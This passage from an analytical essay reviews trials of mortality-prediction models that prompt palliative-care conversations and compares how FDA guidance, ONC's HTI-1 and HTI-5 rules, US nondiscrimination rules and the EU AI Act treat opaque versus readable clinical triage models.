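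Manz and colleagues suggest that the programme made clinicians used to thinking about a patient's risk of death. If so, the model contributed indirectly. But the e-mails counted conversations with any patient, so clinicians could also improve their records by talking to patients who were not on their lists. The later Pennsylvania trial counts somewhat against this second explanation, because adding peer comparison to the text messages there had no further effect. But by then clinicians had known for two years that the cancer centre wanted these conversations.

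Even if the texts did most of the work, a text contains both a reminder and a prediction. To separate them, researchers would need to send the same reminder about patients chosen in some other way. The Duke, Tennessee and Mayo trials have the same limitation. In each, a program picked out patients in both groups, and the researchers varied only what happened next. The four results needed to judge a model are:

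| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model picks | Known | Known |
| The same number of patients picked another way | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these trials show a hospital how much of the benefit depends on using the model, rather than a simple rule, to choose patients. Suppose a team can prompt doctors about 100 patients. If the model chooses them, the prompts raise the number who get a useful visit from 10 to 40. If a nurse chooses them with a simple rule, such as cancer that has spread and two hospital stays this year, the prompts raise it from 10 to 38. A trial that tested only the model would show 30 extra useful visits, but the nurse's rule would have produced 28. If the nurse's rule had raised the number only to 20, then 20 of the 30 extra visits would be due to the model.

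Simple rules seem to work to some extent. *Automated EHR alerts strengthen palliative care access* describes a review that pooled studies of automatic alerts, with triggers ranging from Mayo's system to length of stay in intensive care. The alerts tended to increase consultations, although the studies differed greatly.

The models did better than choosing patients at random. In the Pennsylvania trial, flagged patients were about five times as likely to die during the study as patients in general. But a hospital thinking of buying a model needs to know how the patients it flags compare with those the hospital's own doctors or a short checklist would have chosen.

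### Opaque and readable models in the same clinic

None of these trials compares an opaque model with a readable one. The Tennessee programme had the largest effect and used the readable score, but it also used a default order and a nurse's telephone call, and it measured visits to specialists, while the Pennsylvania trial measured recorded conversations. The Tennessee result shows that a hospital can greatly increase referrals without an opaque model, but not that an opaque model would have done worse with the same default. The Tennessee researchers may be able to find out, since Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* reports that they plan to add machine learning to how they identify patients.

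A direct comparison would not have to be very large. If an opaque model and a points score each chose 40 patients a week, they might agree on 30. Those 30 would get the same offer under either model, so only the ten patients that each model picks alone matter to the comparison. Researchers could offer visits to a random half of the patients picked by only one model. Specialists who don't know which model picked each patient could assess the needs of everyone in both halves. If 60% of one model's patients and 50% of the other's had serious unmet needs, assessing about 390 from each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

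The trials also do not show whether explanations help. Mayo's palliative team saw the factors behind each score, but no group of specialists got the list without the factors. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* describes a pilot in Indiana in which researchers told hospital doctors every variable in the mortality model before sharing its scores. Nine doctors then planned to discuss goals of care, compared with four in an earlier period, but these numbers are small. Knowing the variables, seeing the scores and taking part in a study could each have contributed to the increase.

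### Emergency departments

Palliative outreach mostly adds a service, so success there would not justify letting a model reorder an emergency queue, where moving one patient up delays others. A large emergency-department trial, which did not use machine-learning triage, shows how easily a hospital could misjudge such a change. *Palliative care initiated in the emergency department* describes a programme of staff education and communication workshops that 29 American departments started at different times. The patients were 66 or older, and a score based on their illnesses put their risk of dying soon above 30%.

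Consultant360 reports that across 98,922 visits, the hospitals admitted 64.4% of these patients before the programme and 61.3% afterwards. After adjustment, the odds of admission were 1.03 times as high with the programme, which amounts to no effect. Intensive-care use, return visits and deaths within six months did not change significantly either. Comparing only the raw percentages would wrongly suggest that the programme prevented about 3 admissions in every 100 visits. A hospital whose admission rate fell by three points after it installed a triage model could mistakenly credit the model in the same way. It would also have to check how long patients waited after the model moved them down the queue, and whether any of them got worse.

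### Trials under way

Some newer trials test the alert separately from the action that follows it. *Improving the delivery and equity of inpatient palliative care* describes a nine-hospital trial planned for more than 64,000 patients. The trial will compare usual care with an alert about palliative needs, and with the same alert plus a default order for a consultation. The investigators doubt that information alone will change what clinicians do. If only the default order makes a difference, hospitals will have reason to spend more effort on what follows an alert and less on improving the prediction.

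The largest of these trials covers 48 hospitals in two American health systems, Kaiser Permanente Southern California and Trinity Health. The University of Pennsylvania's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care* began enrolling patients in February 2026 and aims for about 78,000. A mortality score selects people with at least a 70% risk of dying within a year, about 36 hours after they enter hospital. The researchers are assigning hospitals at random to one of three approaches for patients with a risk of 70 to 94%:

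- Usual care.
- Palliative care from the patient's ordinary clinicians, who take online training. An alert asks them to record which of four areas of palliative care they have covered, or to explain why they haven't.
- A specialist consultation that goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it within 24 hours.

Patients with a risk of 95% or more get the default consultation at every hospital.

The main outcome is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital over about six months. Someone who dies on day 60 after 20 days in hospital has a count of 40. The measure is easy to collect for everyone, but it counts a day at home in severe pain the same as a comfortable one. The researchers will therefore survey a random selection of patients about their quality of life, their pain and whether their care matched their goals. These surveys should provide much better evidence of benefit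 than the 78 final surveys in Tennessee. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in November 2029.

All 48 hospitals choose patients by predicted risk of death, so the trial can show whether specialists or trained generalists help those patients more, but not whether the score identified the right patients.

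## What regulators require clinicians to be able to inspect

Neither American nor European law bans opaque models outright or requires trials like these before a hospital uses a triage model. The rules mostly concern what a model's maker must disclose, and whether that information goes to the clinician, the hospital, a regulator or the patient.

Two imaginary products show how the rules work. One is a palliative-care list, like Stanford's, that a company sells to hospitals. It predicts death 3 to 12 months ahead. The other scores patients arriving in an emergency department on their risk of getting worse within hours and suggests the order in which staff should see them. Both use an opaque model.

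### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), software companies feared that the agency would start regulating medical programs broadly, and they pressed Congress to clarify the law. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria:

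1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

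Software that fails any of these criteria is still a device. Its maker can sell it but must follow the device rules, which may require FDA clearance or approval first. The agency then reviews evidence that the product is safe and effective, which is close to what London wants. An opaque model can pass that review, so under the fourth criterion it risks losing only the exemption.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the statute in other ways. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits, what inputs it needs, how its developers built it, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected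 data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe but does not ask for a model's weights.

One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors have time to consider its advice, but the FDA counts it as a device because the maker does not properly disclose the inputs, explain whether the validation data were independent, or identify the key variables behind each recommendation.

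Stanford's first list had the same fault, because it gave Harman names without reasons. A company selling a similar list could disclose the inputs and test results, and add the codes that most influenced each score. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because the FDA wants doctors to be able to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, and the codes listed for the 81-year-old Stanford patient accounted for almost none of his score.

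The statute refers to the basis for the software's recommendation. Harman can see from the chart that a patient is in pain, but not why the program put his risk of death at 95%. The company might argue that she does not rely primarily on the score because she reads the chart herself. But if reading the chart were enough, nearly any decision-support software could pass, because doctors can nearly always read it.

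A points score like the one in Tennessee would qualify more easily, because a doctor can check each point against the record. So the fourth criterion gives companies a reason to build readable models. This is a milder version of Rudin's position, since a company can still choose an opaque model and accept regulation as a device.

### Risk scores and urgent decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about risk scores. It treated software as a device if it gave a patient's risk of a specific disease, on the grounds that such a score went beyond supporting or providing a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance imposed conditions without a basis in the statute and held back innovation.

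The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 and still listed the new version as final in September. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and one that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

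The transplant example is encouraging for the company with the palliative list, because both tools predict death months ahead to help people plan. But the tool in the FDA's example uses clinical characteristics and published evidence. It would lose this leniency if it used data that clinicians do not understand and accept for that purpose. For the same reason, the number of scan visits, which ranked first in one of Stanford's lists of influences, might count against the palliative model.

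Companies also can't be sure the leniency will last, since the FDA could withdraw it as easily as it introduced it. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment and considers this unusual for changes that were more than minor. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) describes the same changes as incremental.

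The FDA still regulates software used for urgent decisions. The heart program becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the FDA thinks a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency also expects time pressure to increase automation bias. Our emergency-department tool would therefore be a device no matter how much its maker disclosed.

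The emergency tool would still count as a device even if it were readable. The FDA also treats an algorithm as a device if it uses a radiologist's report and other patient information to advise whether to send someone to a major stroke centre. A doctor could understand every step of such an algorithm and still have no time to check it. Here the FDA's reasoning resembles the argument from stakes.

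The FDA's approach to less urgent decisions assumes that a doctor with enough time and information will use her own judgement. Jabbour's experiment with biased models gives reason to doubt this. Disclosure makes a proper review possible, but the FDA can't know whether clinicians do one without seeing how they use the product. The agency does say that some developers may have to run usability tests.

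### The disappearing model card

Another American rule, HTI-1, covers hospital record systems certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that HTI-1 requires developers to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with a certified system. ONC compares this information to a "model card", a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and performance.

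HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024) lists established risk scores, custom machine-learning models and large language models among the tools HTI-1 covers. The government hoped clinicians would use the information disclosed under the rule to judge whether a tool was fair, valid and safe. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports the government's estimate that certified systems support care at more than 96% of hospitals.

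The rule was meant for tools like Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, because Epic supplies both the index and the record system, and Lu and colleagues had found gaps in the index's documentation. The record system's developer would not have the same duty for a palliative list that a hospital built itself or bought separately. An opaque model could comply, since the rule requires a description of the model but does not require that anyone be able to follow its calculations.

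The rule's main disclosure duties are due to end on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes all the source information requirements, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The final rule removes only 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 that ONC proposed removing in December 2025.

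When ONC proposed the cut, it said that nobody had shown the information to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the requirements, according to the summary of its letter in TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that hospitals would have to vet AI tools without standard disclosures, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

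The developers' complaint is fair if the purpose was to help a doctor at the bedside, who is unlikely to open a page about training data while a patient waits. But the hospital committee that chooses a model needs this information, and it is useful even if only a few people read it once. It is also much of what Theunissen and Browning mean by an institutional explanation. From 28 December, hospitals will have to ask for this information in their contracts, which will probably be easier for a large hospital system than for a small rural hospital. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6.

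### Looking for discrimination

Hospitals that receive federal funds also have duties under section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), which forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through a "patient care decision support tool". The term includes non-automated tools, so the rule applies to paper checklists as well as neural networks. According to National Law Review, the health department's civil rights office became interested in the subject after it learned of possible bias in states' use of AI in their Covid-19 crisis plans.

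Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The section was still in force in the July 2026 edition of the regulations. A hospital using the Stanford network would have to examine it, because the network's inputs include age, sex, race and ethnicity. The emergency tool would almost certainly use age.

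An opaque model can comply, because a hospital can compare results between groups without following the model's reasoning. Not knowing the model's inputs is a bigger obstacle. HTI-1 required developers to disclose whether a predictive tool used characteristics such as race and sex, so its repeal will make it harder for some hospitals to find out which tools they need to examine.

The rule also has a gap because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a cost-prediction program that disadvantaged Black patients without using race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to a program like that, but if it used none of the listed characteristics, the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem.

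### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale.

Our emergency tool falls under Annex III. The palliative list is not an emergency system, but it is probably a medical device, because the EU definition includes software for predicting the course of a disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment, which would make the palliative list high-risk too. A hospital that builds such a tool for its own use can sometimes avoid this assessment, and the tool may then not be high-risk.

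Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions should also cover any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

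Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override that output. Another article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The emergency nurse would therefore need the authority to change the order of the queue.

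Whether an opaque model can satisfy Article 13 depends on what it means to interpret an output. On a modest reading, the palliative team has to know that 0.9 means a 90% chance of death within a certain period, how often such predictions come true, and that the score does not measure pain. An opaque model's maker can tell them all of this. On a stricter reading, the team also has to know why a particular patient got 0.9, which would make compliance much harder. The words "where applicable" favour the modest reading, but no court can have settled this for triage tools, because these duties do not apply yet.

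The requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A tool on the market before its date is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, so hospitals could be using exempt models for years.

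Article 86 gives patients a direct right to an explanation. When a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the hospital to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is outside the chapter whose dates the Omnibus moved, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those systems do not apply until December 2027, so the article probably has little effect before then.

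Suppose the emergency tool gives a man with chest pain a low score and he waits three hours. The hospital could tell him that the software suggested low priority and that a nurse agreed because his heart tracing and blood pressure were normal. This would probably satisfy Article 86, even if nobody could explain the score. If the nurse had just followed the software, the hospital would have little to tell him beyond the score. The right to an explanation therefore gives hospitals a reason to have someone review each case.

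The man may also learn that he can ask, because hospitals have to tell people when they use an Annex III system to help make decisions about them. Neither right covers a tool that is high-risk only as a medical device, so the woman whose sparse record kept her off the palliative list would have no right under the Act to hear about the list or ask why she was not on it. This would change if a public hospital used the score to decide who was eligible for palliative care, because Annex III separately covers decisions about eligibility for public services, including healthcare.

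### Who gets what information

| Rule | Who gets the information | Palliative list | Emergency tool | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's independent-review criterion | Clinicians | Might avoid device rules with enough disclosure | Device regardless of disclosure | Readable models; stakes, for urgent uses |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Users of the record system | Covered if the record developer supplies it | Same | Tested accuracy |
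| Section 92.210 | No disclosure required | Hospital checks for discrimination | Same | None of the four |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospital and its staff | Probably from August 2028 | From December 2027 | Stakes and clinician review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Patients who ask | Probably not covered | Covered | Patients are owed reasons |

None of these American rules entitles a patient to an explanation of a score. The FDA's exemption applies only to software for professionals, and a program that gives recommendations to patients is a device. A patient advocate could fairly object that the law lets a company leave the patient uninformed as long as it satisfies the doctor. The doctor can pass on what she has learned, but the exemption doesn't require her to mention the software.

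European digital-rights groups such as EDRi opposed the Omnibus, saying it weakened people's protections. The delay means that the Act's safeguards will not cover a patient whom an emergency tool wrongly ranks low in early 2027. Makers of medical devices have complained about having to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply directly. A company planning for August 2028 would need to check whether that proposal was adopted. If it became law in that form, the emergency tool would still be listed in Annex III, but the palliative list could lose the Act's transparency and oversight requirements before they had ever applied to it.
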